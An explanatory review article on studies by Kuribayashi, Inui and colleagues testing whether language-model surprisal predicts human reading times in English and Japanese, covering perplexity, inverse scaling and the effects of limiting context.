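# Do Language Models Process Text Like Humans? The Reading-Time Studies of Tatsuki Kuribayashi, Kentaro Inui and Colleagues

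## How a language model's predictions are compared with human reading

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, based on the words before it. Human readers have expectations about upcoming words, and they look longer at words that the context makes unlikely than at likely ones. Since 2021, the computational linguists Tatsuki Kuribayashi and Kentaro Inui, with several colleagues, have studied how well a model's probabilities predict these reading times and which models predict them best.

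Kuribayashi, Inui and their colleagues call a model "human-like" if its word probabilities help predict how long people look at each word. This is a narrower claim than the term suggests, because a model can do well on this test even if the way it computes those probabilities has nothing in common with how people process text.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues reported in *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (2021) that better prediction did not lead to a better match with Japanese readers. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022), they got a better match by hiding most of the preceding text from the models. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), they found that the inner processing steps of large models match readers better than the output does.

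Kuribayashi is first author of all three papers, and Inui and Yohei Oseki of the University of Tokyo are co-authors of all three. Kuribayashi took his doctorate under Inui at Tohoku University in Japan and has been an assistant professor at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, since August 2025, according to the slides of his talk *Signature of (Non-)Human-Like Sentence Processing in Large Language Models*. Inui works at MBZUAI, Tohoku and the Japanese research institute RIKEN.

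### Surprisal theory

The link between probability and reading time comes from psycholinguistics. Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that a reader keeps every grammatical analysis of the sentence so far in play, and that the effort on a new word depends on how much probability belonged to the analyses which the word rules out. Hale's example was "The horse raced past the barn fell". This is a garden-path sentence: its opening invites a wrong analysis (the horse did the racing) that a later word forces the reader to revise. With a toy grammar, Hale computed a predicted effort of 1 bit or less on each of the first six words and 5.9 bits on "fell", where English speakers stumble. (One bit corresponds to one halving of probability.)

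Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same quantity from a different starting point. Suppose that a reader holds a probability distribution over all the interpretations *T* that the sentence might turn out to have, and that the effort of reading a word is the size of the update to that distribution. Levy's yardstick for the update is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A new word *w* eliminates the interpretations that are incompatible with it. The surviving ones keep their proportions, so the probability of each rises by the same factor, 1/P(*w*). Relative entropy is the average logarithm of that factor, and since the factor is the same for every survivor, the average is easy to take:

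$$D(P_{\text{after}} \,\|\, P_{\text{before}}) = \sum_T P_{\text{after}}(T)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(T)}{P_{\text{before}}(T)} = -\log P(w)$$

The interpretations have dropped out of the result. Only the probability of the word remains, and its negative logarithm is the word's surprisal.

If reading time depended on plain probability rather than its logarithm, all words with a probability below about 2% would take roughly the same time to read, because their probabilities hardly differ. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* reports that reading times in this range keep rising as words become less likely, roughly linearly with surprisal, across several datasets and language models.

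### Surprisal and perplexity

For the *i*-th word of a text, surprisal is

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A word that the model predicts with certainty has a surprisal of 0. Most current models work on fragments of words, so researchers add the fragments' surprisals to get the whole word's surprisal.

Perplexity is the usual score for how well a model predicts a text of *N* words:

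$$\text{PPL} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})^{-1/N}$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the words in a text, and lower is better. Its base-2 logarithm is the average surprisal per word. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ in how surprisal varies from word to word, and that variation is what matters for reading times.

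An invented example makes this concrete. Three models each predict the same two words:

| Model | Probability of word 1 | Probability of word 2 | Perplexity | Surprisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 | 1 and 3 bits |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 and 2 bits |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 and 1 bits |

If a reader slows down on the second word, only model A matches that behavior. Model B does not, although it has the same perplexity as A, and neither does model C, although it predicts the text better than both. Perplexity alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model matches human reading, and a model can in principle get better at predicting text while getting worse at predicting how people read it.

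### Psychometric predictive power

The group uses psychometric predictive power (PPP, also written ΔLogLik or ΔLL in their papers) to score how well a model's predictions match human reading. The measure of human reading is usually gaze duration, the total time the eyes rest on a word the first time they reach it, before moving to another word.

The calculation starts with a baseline regression, which predicts gaze durations from things that affect readers whatever the context: how long the word is, how frequent it is, and where it stands in the text. A second regression has the same ingredients plus the model's surprisal. Each regression has a log-likelihood, which is higher the more probable the regression makes the reading times that people actually produced. PPP is the gain, divided by the number *N* of reading times:

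$$\text{PPP} = \frac{\log L_{\text{with surprisal}} - \log L_{\text{baseline}}}{N}$$

A PPP of zero means that surprisal does not improve predictions of reading time beyond what length, frequency and position already provide. The regression estimates how many milliseconds of reading time correspond to each bit of surprisal, so the model's surprisals only need to rise and fall where reading times do.

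The values are very small. Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, compared seven language models on 289,726 gaze durations and found total gains between 151 and 284, or about 0.0005 to 0.001 per gaze duration. Researchers divide by *N* so that they can compare corpora of different sizes. Kuribayashi and colleagues, who print their values multiplied by 1,000, warned in 2022 against taking the small numbers as a sign that differences do not matter.

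The total gain determines whether the improvement is reliable. If surprisal did not help predict reading times, twice the total gain would follow a chi-square distribution. Goodkind and Bicknell added two surprisal terms. If neither helped, the doubled gain would average 2 and exceed 6 only about one time in twenty. Their doubled gains range from 302 to 568.

A reliable effect can still be modest. In a Hong Kong talk, *Cognitive (Im)plausibility of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi (2024) gives plain rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.32 between surprisal and reading time for six large models on English eye-tracking data. A correlation of 1 would mean that surprisal and reading time put the words in the same order. Most of the variation in how long readers look at a word therefore comes from other factors.

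The effort that a word demands can also show up on the next word, an effect psycholinguists call spillover. English studies therefore usually include the surprisal of the preceding one to three words in the regression. In Goodkind and Bicknell's best model, the coefficient for the previous word's surprisal was larger than the one for the current word's (4.57 against 3.04). *Text difficulty modulates the surprisal effect in self-paced reading* reports the same delay in a self-paced reading experiment, where readers press a key to bring up each word. Reading times were longer after high-surprisal words, whichever of the study's four models was used to calculate surprisal. However, Kennedy, Pynte and colleagues, in *Frequency and predictability effects in the Dundee Corpus*, saw little evidence that a word's properties generally spill over in that corpus, which Goodkind and Bicknell also used.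 Including the extra terms does little harm if there is no spillover, since the regression can set their coefficients close to zero.

### The two eye-tracking corpora

The Dundee Corpus is the main English source for this line of work. *An influence over eye movements in reading* describes how ten British and ten French young adults read newspaper articles on a screen, five lines at a time. The articles contained more than 52,000 words in each language. The studies discussed here use the English half.

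Its Japanese counterpart is BCCWJ-EyeTrack, described in *Reading-Time Annotations for Balanced Corpus of Contemporary Written Japanese* (Asahara, Ono and Miyamoto, 2016). Asahara and colleagues built it because eye-tracking data were rare for languages written without spaces between words. They had 24 native speakers read excerpts of ordinary Japanese text, sometimes with added spaces and sometimes without.

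The spaces, where present, fall between *bunsetsu*, and the corpus has one reading time for each of these units. A bunsetsu is a phrasal unit: at least one content element together with the grammatical elements that follow it. Kuribayashi and colleagues give a sentence meaning "She bought a red bag", *kanojo-ga akai kaban-o kat-ta*, which has four of them. *Kaban-o*, for instance, is "bag" plus the marker of a direct object. In 2021 the team worked with these data:

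| | Dundee Corpus (English) | BCCWJ-EyeTrack (Japanese) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 20 | 20 |
| Sentences | 2,478 | 218 |
| Units with reading times | 51,501 words | 1,643 bunsetsu |
| Readers per article | 10 | 12 |
| Gaze durations in the analysis | 214,955 | 6,009 |
| Average gaze duration | 227 ms | 362 ms |
| Average word fragments per unit | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The Japanese dataset is much smaller, with about one gaze duration for every 36 in English. In preliminary tests, the surprisal of preceding units did not help predict Japanese gaze durations, so Kuribayashi and colleagues left the spillover terms out of the Japanese regressions. They suspect it did not help because the Japanese unit, the bunsetsu, holds more material than an English word.

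### What researchers believed around 2020

By 2020, researchers in the field thought that the models that predict text best also match human readers best. Goodkind and Bicknell had tested seven models, with perplexities ranging from 291 for a bigram model, which sees only one preceding word, down to 73 for a blend of a neural network and a 5-gram model. The gain from surprisal rose almost linearly as perplexity fell, and perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in it. They had reason to expect a result like this, because language models at the time were substantially worse than people at guessing the next word, so a model that improved was presumably becoming more like a human reader.

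Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, tested the idea more broadly, with over two dozen models of four types, training sets of four sizes and three sets of English reading times. Lower perplexity again went with higher PPP. The relationship was statistically significant for three of the four training sets, but not quite for the largest (p = 0.07).

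In both studies, perplexity only partly predicted how well a model fit human reading. On Dundee, the n-gram models of Wilcox and colleagues, which rely on counts of short word sequences, had about twice the perplexity of neural models trained on the same small datasets but a higher average PPP. Goodkind and Bicknell's neural network had a much lower perplexity than their 5-gram model (113 versus 169), but the total gain was almost the same (231 versus 228). These results looked like exceptions to the rule that models that predict text more accurately also fit readers better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) describes that link as a consistent finding of the earlier studies, though almost all of the evidence came from English.

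### What a match can say about how people read

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level concerns the goal of the computation, the algorithmic level the procedure that reaches the goal, and the implementational level the physical machinery. In their 2025 paper, Kuribayashi and colleagues place surprisal theory at the computational level. The theory holds that readers predict upcoming material and that unpredictable material takes more effort to process. Comparing language models is meant to help identify the algorithm readers use to make these predictions.

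Levy's version of the theory makes that step harder than it sounds. Levy calls surprisal a causal bottleneck, meaning that two systems that give every word the same probability predict the same reading difficulty, however they work inside. Levy applies this to an earlier finding that the probability of a word given just the one before it predicts eye movements. The finding does not show that readers keep track of word pairs, because their expectations may come from something much richer that correlates with word-pair statistics. The same caution applies to any model that fits well with little context.

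Levy finds the bottleneck convenient because it lets a theory of reading effort stay neutral about mental grammar. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) regard that neutrality as the problem, at least when the probabilities come from a large neural network that nobody fully understands. They argue that a number from such a network doesn't specify what the reader is computing or how. They list the 2021 Kuribayashi paper among works that sacrifice explanation for predictive power.

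Their evidence comes from GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, three models of similar size. The final probabilities that GPT-2 and Pythia give to human sentence completions correlate at 0.92, but the two models reach them differently. In Pythia, the probability of a word that people would choose builds up gradually from one processing step to the next, whereas in GPT-2 it changes sharply at the end. Pythia's early steps mostly favour code fragments and punctuation, while GPT-2's favour common English words from the start.

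This experiment used sentence completions, not reading times. It weakens the inference from a good fit to a shared mechanism, but PPP can still measure which model's probabilities are closer to the reader's. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues add a case from Natural Stories, a popular corpus of self-paced reading times that Wilcox and colleagues also used. In 2025 its maintainers discovered that the original release had matched the reading times to the wrong words, off by one position. Surprisal had seemed to fit those misaligned times well for years. Spillover may explain some of that success, but the error still raises doubts about whether surprisal was measuring the effort of reading a given word. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues want researchers to commit to the kinds of model they consider cognitively plausible, and give reasons, before treating the one with the highest PPP as the best account of a reader.

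## The 2021 study: better prediction did not mean a better match in Japanese

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested whether the English finding that lower perplexity goes with higher PPP also holds in Japanese, which has a very different structure. They trained 111 models for each language, ranging from very poor to fairly good predictors, and looked at how PPP changed as perplexity fell.

Most of the models were neural networks of three kinds: a large Transformer (the design behind most current language models), a small Transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that reads text item by item and keeps a running memory. The LSTM had about as many parameters as the small Transformer. The team trained each kind on all of the training text, a tenth of it, and a hundredth of it, and saved copies after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 parameter updates. This gave 36 settings, each with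 three random starting points, for a total of 108 neural models. The team also used a 3-gram, a 4-gram and a 5-gram model.

The full training text contained about 4 million sentences in English and 5 million in Japanese. The team then compared the models with gaze durations from the Dundee Corpus and BCCWJ-EyeTrack.

### Results

The main results are rank correlations between perplexity and PPP. Lower perplexity means better prediction and higher PPP means a closer match to human readers, so a negative correlation means that better predictors tend to match readers better.

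| Models | Rank correlation | As prediction improves, the match with readers |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.87 | improves |
| Japanese, perplexity above 400 | −0.68 | improves |
| Japanese, perplexity below 400 | +0.53 | gets worse |

In Japanese, learning to predict better improved the match with human reading times up to a point, then worsened it. The best match came from an LSTM trained for 1,000 updates on a tenth of the training text. Japanese models stopped at 1,000 updates generally matched reading times better than those trained longer. More training text and more updates both raised PPP in English, but neither did in Japanese.

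Surprisal from every Japanese model still significantly improved the prediction of gaze durations. The result is therefore consistent with surprisal theory, but it is evidence against assuming that the model that best predicts text is also the best model of a human reader. In their conference slides, Kuribayashi and colleagues asked whether successive GPT models would approach a human reader in the limit. Tohoku University (2021) similarly told the Japanese press that the study bears on whether building ever larger language models would eventually produce a model of human cognition.

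After submitting the paper, the team found and fixed problems in how they had prepared the English data. The slides therefore give the English correlation as −0.81 instead of the paper's −0.87, and refer readers to the project's code repository for the updated results. The English pattern remains after the correction, and the Japanese correlations are the same in the paper and the slides.

### The proposed explanation: uniform information density

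To explain why the two languages differ, Kuribayashi and colleagues start from the uniform information density hypothesis, the idea that speakers try to spread information evenly over an utterance. If they succeed, every part of a sentence should take about the same effort to read. Gaze durations are much less even in Japanese than in English. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.84 in Japanese and 0.34 in English. English gaze durations also stay nearly level throughout a sentence, whereas Japanese readers speed up towards the end. One possible reason, which the team took from earlier work on word order, is that Japanese puts the verb last. There are fewer verbs than nouns, and the subject and object have already narrowed the choice of verb.

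Kuribayashi and colleagues also argue that training pushes a language model's surprisals towards an even, low level. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to each word that actually comes next, so a perfect score would mean a probability of 1, and therefore a surprisal of 0, for every word. That would do little harm in English, where reading effort is fairly even anyway, but it would erase the unevenness that surprisals need to match reading effort in Japanese.

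There is a problem with this step. A perfect score is only possible on text that the model has memorized. On new text, the average surprisal has two parts, as Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*, set out:

$$\text{average surprisal} = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here *p* is the true distribution of the language, *q* is the model's, *H*(*p*) is the unpredictability of the language itself, and *D* is the relative entropy between the two distributions. Training can shrink *D* but not *H*(*p*). Even a model that had learned Japanese perfectly would give uneven surprisals, with high values wherever Japanese is hard to predict. Lowering all surprisals by the same proportion wouldn't reduce PPP, because the regression can compensate with a larger coefficient. The explanation works only if training flattens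 the particular differences in surprisal that correspond to differences in reading time.

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested for this with syntactic categories. They classified each Japanese reading unit as nominal, verbal, modifying or other, because category explained more of the variation in gaze duration than the other linguistic factors they tried. Readers spend less time on verbal and modifying units. They treated each model's surprisals as the gaze durations of a simulated reader, and measured how much adding the category improved a regression.

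Models with higher PPP showed a stronger effect of category. Below a perplexity of 400, the effect weakened as perplexity fell, with a correlation of 0.45 (0.34 by rank). These results give the explanation modest support. The measure captures how strongly surprisal varies by category but not whether it varies in the same direction as reading time, so a model with unusually high surprisal on verbs could also score well. There was no parallel test in English.

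However, models with lower perplexity showed another Japanese reading pattern more strongly (rank correlation −0.77). Readers tend to find a word easier when more of its modifiers have come before it, which psycholinguists call anti-locality. Because further training weakened one human-like pattern and strengthened another, its effect is hard to describe as a general push towards uniformity. Kuribayashi and colleagues point out this exception and note that anti-locality matters less for Japanese gaze durations than category does.

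### How solid is the Japanese result?

The study is smaller than its 111 Japanese models make it look, because all of them were tested on the same 218 sentences. Any peculiarity of those sentences affects every model's result, and adding models or random starting points can't fix that. In the slides, the team conceded that they could not rule out corpus size, noise in the eye-tracking data or the experimental settings as causes of the difference.

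Another concern is that the Japanese reading units, the bunsetsu, are larger than English words. The team didn't expect this to cause a problem, because of an earlier theoretical argument that adding up surprisal over smaller pieces brings it closer to human effort. Oh and Schuler, whose English study is discussed below, suspect that it did affect the results. Larger units could also explain some of the extra variation in Japanese gaze durations, since a bunsetsu can be a single short word or a word with several grammatical elements attached.

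The paper gives no independent reason for splitting the data at 400, which appears to be where the curve turns. Splitting points where they seem to peak makes opposite slopes on the two sides likely, even when part of the peak is noise, so −0.68 and +0.53 probably overstate how sharp the turn is. The 400 figure also has no meaning outside this experiment. The Japanese models chose among 100,000 word fragments and the English ones among 32,000, and *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) warns that languages can differ in how hard they are to predict and how well they divide into fragments. The finding that Japanese models matched best after only 1,000 updates does not depend on the split.

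Even if the reversal is real, it may have little to do with Japanese itself. English and Japanese differ in writing system, word order, case marking and how freely speakers drop pronouns, and a comparison of two languages can't separate the effects of these differences. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2020) had already found that, even in English, lower perplexity did not always bring a better fit among LSTMs, Transformers and ready-made models. A more reliable guide to fit was how well a model's probabilities agreed with people's guesses of the next word.

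### Thirteen other languages

The main evidence against a general failure outside English comes from a 2023 study by Wilcox and colleagues. They trained 104 models on Wikipedia text in 13 languages: Dutch, English, Estonian, Finnish, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian, Korean, Norwegian, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. All were six-layer Transformers, and within each language they differed only in the amount of training text, which rose in eight steps from 1 million word fragments to everything available. The reading times came from MECO, a corpus in which people read comparable encyclopedia-style passages in their own language.

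In 11 of the 13 languages, models that predicted better also matched readers better, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.98. In Finnish and German, the correlations were positive but not significant. These regressions included both surprisal and entropy, which is the expected surprisal of a word given the preceding text. With surprisal alone, as in the 2021 study, the pattern still held in 10 languages. Korean no longer showed it, and German showed a significant correlation in the opposite direction.

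Turkish and Korean are evidence against the word-order account. Both also put the verb last, but Turkish follows the rule in both analyses and Korean follows it in one. MECO had no Japanese data at the time. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the Japanese writing system, which mixes syllable signs with Chinese characters, might explain the Japanese result.

But their study did not directly replicate the Japanese one. In 2021 the clearest sign of the reversal was that models matched reading times less well after more training updates. Wilcox and colleagues did not compare stages of training. They stopped training each model when its predictions on separate validation text no longer improved. With eight models per language, they also had less chance of detecting a curve that rises and then falls.

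### Inverse scaling in English

By then the rule was also failing in English for larger models. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) compared 17 ready-made models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. Within each family, the smallest model matched readers best, and the match generally got worse as size increased. The same trend appeared in self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and in eye-tracking data from Dundee, so it does not depend on the alignment error in Natural Stories.

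Researchers call this inverse scaling. Oh and Schuler looked for its source in the regressions' errors. The larger the model, the more the regressions underestimated reading times on names, other nouns and adjectives. A large model assigns very low surprisal to "Presley" after "Elvis", but people still take time to read it. On nouns and adjectives, surprisal typically fell by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models, a bigger drop than for text as a whole. Because larger models generally give lower surprisals, the regression fits a larger coefficient. It therefore overestimates reading times for words such as "would" and "and", whose surprisal hardly differs between models.

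*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (2024) traces the effect to rare words, where inverse scaling was strongest across four model families and four corpora. Models learn these words late in training, and larger models learn them better, which would explain why both size and long training worsen the match. In English, the match starts to decline after about 2 billion word fragments of training.

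The idea that models predict rare words better than readers do is a more specific explanation than uniform information density, and it avoids the problem with the training objective. Oh and Schuler suggest that it could also apply to the Japanese result. But the Japanese training set had only 146 million fragments, and nobody has shown that rare words caused the decline in Japanese. Kuribayashi's group next proposed, in 2022, that models use more of the preceding context than readers do.

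Oh and Schuler also found that the small models from the earlier English studies generally matched readers less well than the ready-made ones. They suggest that as prediction improves, the match gets better among small models and worse among large ones. If so, Wilcox and colleagues saw only the improvement because their best models were far weaker predictors than the ones Oh and Schuler tested. This does not easily explain the Japanese results, where the match declined even though the models were also small.

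Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests and give answers people prefer, does not fix the mismatch. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023), a study without Inui, tested 26 English models, some of them instruction-tuned. Inverse scaling appeared again among the base models, which had not been tuned this way. On Dundee, PPP (multiplied by 1,000) was 15.65 for a model with 125 million parameters and 8.21 for one with 70 billion.

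Instruction tuning raises perplexity, so inverse scaling predicts a better match. Instead, the tuned models fell below the trend line of the base models in 32 of 34 comparisons, meaning that they matched readers worse than base models of equal perplexity would. But when Kuribayashi and colleagues compared each model with its untuned version, tuning did not always lower PPP. The smallest LLaMA-2 model got worse on Dundee (from 10.33 to 8.97) but better on Natural Stories (from 6.41 to 7.07), and the Falcon models tended to improve.

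### Both patterns in Chinese

A study of Chinese by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, complicates the idea that a model's size determines how well it matches human readers. They trained models of five sizes on the same 30 billion fragments of Chinese text and compared them with people reading a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. The table gives the total gain in log-likelihood for gaze duration, averaged over the later part of training. The totals depend on the size of each corpus, so they are comparable only within a row.

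| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| News | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| Encyclopedia | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |

Larger models matched readers of the novel better and readers of the encyclopedia passages worse. For news, the match peaked at 70 million parameters. The models and the language were the same for all three, so the language and writing system can't explain the difference, and model size can't explain it on its own.

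Zhu and colleagues tested one possible cause, that models match readers best while their surprisals stay close to those of simple n-gram models. For news and encyclopedia text, the match declined as the models moved away from n-gram surprisal. But the largest model moved equally far from n-gram surprisal on the novel and the news, yet after its best point in training, its gain for gaze duration fell by only 1% on the novel, compared with 27% on the news. Genre is an obvious possible explanation for this difference, but the comparison included only one novel, so something else peculiar to that corpus could be the cause.

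So the 2021 study, which compared one English corpus with one Japanese corpus, can't establish a difference between the two languages. The Japanese reversal is still a good counterexample to the rule that better prediction always brings a better match, but testing whether it is a property of Japanese would require several kinds of Japanese text and many more than 218 sentences.

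## The 2022 study: models given less context matched readers better

A transformer can use every earlier word in its input at once, however distant, while human working memory is much more limited. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspected that this difference makes transformers worse models of reading. In their 2022 paper, they tested this by removing most of each sentence from the models' input. If readers make little use of distant words, models without access to those words should match reading times better.

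### Lossy-context surprisal

Surprisal theory explains reading effort by prediction alone. According to memory-based theories, a reader often has to retrieve an earlier word to understand the current one, and this gets harder as the distance between them grows. In *Lossy-Context Surprisal*, Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020) give the example of "Bob threw the trash out", which is easy to read but becomes awkward if a long description of the trash separates "threw" from "out". Experiments with specially written sentences reliably find such effects for some constructions, but the evidence from ordinary text is mixed. Futrell and colleagues cite an analysis of the Dundee Corpus that found the effect for nouns but not for words in general.

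Their own theory combines memory with prediction. The difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal given what the reader remembers of the context, instead of the context itself:

$$\text{difficulty}(w_i) \propto -\log p(w_i \mid m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the reader's memory of the words $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$. If the memory is perfect, this is ordinary surprisal. If "threw" has faded from memory, "out" becomes less expected and so harder to read.

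A reader with an incomplete memory can still guess what the missing words might have been. *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure* gives the resulting prediction as an average over possible contexts *c*, each weighted by its probability given the memory:

$$p(w \mid m) = \sum_c p(w \mid c)\,p(c \mid m)$$

Kuribayashi and colleagues used a much cruder kind of forgetting. They deleted everything except the last *n* − 1 words and called the result n-gram surprisal. On their conference poster, Kuribayashi and colleagues use the phrase "people wearing a red hat come". To calculate the surprisal of "come", a model has the following to go on:

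| Context length | Visible words before "come" |
|---|---|
| Full | people wearing a red hat |
| 3-gram | red hat |
| 2-gram | hat |

The plural "people" makes "come" a reasonable continuation when the model is given the full context. If it is given only "hat", "comes" would be the better guess, so the surprisal of "come" should go up.

### The design

The team tested 40 models, 36 of which they trained themselves. These were an LSTM, a small transformer and a larger transformer, each trained in English and Japanese, with three random starting points and two versions of the training text. The other four were OpenAI's English GPT-2 models. The team calculated surprisal from each model at seven context lengths: 2-, 3-, 5-, 7-, 10- and 20-gram, and full, which covered the sentence so far but no earlier sentences. The reading times were gaze durations from the Dundee Corpus and BCCWJ-EyeTrack.

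A model trained on whole sentences rarely has to predict a mid-sentence word from only the word before it. A change in PPP could therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than anything related to human memory. To prevent this, the team cut each training sentence in two at a random point and joined the pieces in random order, with a marker at each break. A model trained on this text learns to predict words from a fragment of a sentence, which amounts to averaging over the possible missing contexts, as in the formula above.

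Models trained on the second, uncut version of the training text showed a slightly smaller advantage for short contexts, so unfamiliar input did not create the advantage. This check applies only indirectly to the GPT-2 results because retraining GPT-2 was too expensive.

### Results

The table shows average PPP, multiplied by 1,000.

| Language | Model | Parameters | Full context | 2-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
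| English | GPT-2 XL | 1,558M | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| English | GPT-2 large | 774M | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| English | GPT-2 medium | 345M | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| English | Larger transformer | 335M | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| English | GPT-2 small | 117M | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| English | Small transformer | 29M | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| English | LSTM | 27M | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Japanese | Larger transformer | 404M | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Japanese | Small transformer | 55M | 10.7 | 12.8 |
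| Japanese | LSTM | 54M | 10.6 | 11.9 |

The improvement was statistically significant for every model except the two smallest English ones. The models matched readers better even though they predicted the text less well, with perplexity rising steadily as the team shortened the context. The team saw the same pattern when it replaced the sharp cutoff with random deletion, in which more distant words were more likely to be removed.

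In English, larger models gained more, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between size and gain. The Japanese correlation of 0.50 is weak evidence because it comes from only three types of model, and the small transformer gained slightly more than the larger one. But a separate test on the regression errors found a bigger improvement for the largest Japanese model than for the LSTM (p = 0.024).

In English, hiding context mostly brought the large models up to the level that small models reached with full context. GPT-2 XL with one visible word scored 7.4, the same as the small LSTM with the whole sentence. The Japanese result is stronger because even the small models improved well beyond the best full-context score.

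With six preceding words visible, GPT-2 XL scored 5.8, hardly better than with the full sentence. Almost all of its improvement came from hiding the second to sixth words back. Losing those words too would be a very severe limit on human memory, but Kuribayashi and colleagues think it may not be absurd, since languages tend to keep related words close together, even when the choice is between an average distance of one word and two.

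### Which words need more context?

The team also looked for words whose reading times were easier to predict with the full context than with one word of context. They looked only at the later parts of sentences, where the two conditions differ most, and compared the squared errors of the two regressions.

In English, long context gave no advantage on words whose grammatical partners are far away. In Japanese, it helped when the average distance to those partners was two or three units, but not when it was longer. If long context matters for connecting distant words, it should have helped most where the partners were farthest away.

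The type of grammatical relation seemed to matter more. In English, long context helped most with discourse elements (a category that includes interjections) and least with forms of "be" that link a subject to a description. In Japanese, the extremes were adverbial clauses and a class of noun phrases that express things like place or time. The differences between types were significant overall (p = 0.029 in English and 0.038 in Japanese). The team then compared the highest and lowest types in each language and got p-values of 0.012 and 0.019, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Choosing the extremes after seeing the data makes a low p-value likely even by chance, so these comparisons only suggest which constructions to test in a new study. Kuribayashi and colleagues note that testing more pairs would require a correction and could lead to a more conservative conclusion.

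### Does the effect come from memory?

Kuribayashi and colleagues do not claim that people process text the way 2-gram models do. They compare their result to the effect of word frequency, which is strong but does not show that readers ignore context. They also suggest that eye movements may reflect only local, shallow parts of sentence processing.

Their most testable caution is that hiding context may improve the match simply because a model that sees less text is less confident about the next word. Raising a model's temperature also lowers its confidence, by bringing the probabilities of the possible next words closer together, but it doesn't hide any text. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023) did this with the four GPT-2 models in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*. On Dundee, PPP rose by 23% for the smallest model and 43% for the largest. Hiding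 context had raised it by about 10% and 32%. The regressions differed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but both methods improved the match, especially for the largest model.

This makes it hard to attribute the English result to memory specifically. However, confidence alone may not explain the effect of temperature. Liu and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from words that the model splits into several fragments, which suggests that part of the effect comes from how models handle long or unusual words.

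### Building memory limits into the model

Kuribayashi and colleagues limited context by deleting some of the model's input, while later studies changed the model itself. A transformer uses attention scores to weight each earlier word's contribution to a prediction. It calculates several sets of these scores in parallel, each in a unit called an attention head.

Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, used a method called ALiBi, which lowers a word's score in proportion to its distance, at a different rate in each head. They trained two-layer models on about 2 billion word fragments and added up the log-likelihood gains across six English corpora:

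| Model | Total gain |
|---|---|
| No recency bias | 2,149 |
| ALiBi added after training | 2,088 |
| ALiBi during training and testing | 2,553 |
| Same, but with one rate for all heads (best of seven) | 2,288 |

A recency bias improved the match, but only if the model was trained with it. It is less clear that the bias worked by imitating human forgetting. The best model needed a mixture of rates, including one so gentle that distant words stayed accessible, and it predicted text better than the model without the bias, whereas in the 2022 study the match improved as prediction got worse. The improvement was also uneven. First-pass reading times on Dundee showed no gain (508 without the bias, 507 with it), while about 62% of the total improvement came from GECO, a corpus of people reading an Agatha Christie novel.

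Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, got the opposite result with a memory decay designed to resemble that of humans. Their models kept the last few words perfectly and lost earlier ones gradually, at the same rate in every attention head. The training text, up to 100 million words, was similar in amount and kind to what children encounter. They trained the models in pairs, with the same random starting point and the same text in the same order, so that only the memory differed.

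The forgetful models learned language slightly better, scoring 1.0 percentage points higher on a grammar test with the smaller training set and 2.3 higher with the larger one. But they matched readers worse on both Natural Stories and Dundee. The match worsened mainly on rare words, as in the inverse scaling of large models. Unlike large models, though, the forgetful models did not systematically underestimate how long people spend on those words, so Thamma and Heilbron don't think superhuman knowledge of rare words can explain their result.

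Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared several kinds of memory limit in models with two or four layers, trained on three sets of text. No limit significantly improved the match with reading times in any of the six combinations of model depth and training text. A limit that lets each layer look back only a few word fragments, the closest counterpart to the 2022 study, made the match significantly worse in all six. Limits that reduce attention depending on which words come in between, rather than on distance alone, ranked first in five of the six. This fits theories that similar words interfere with each other in memory, but the differences were not significant.

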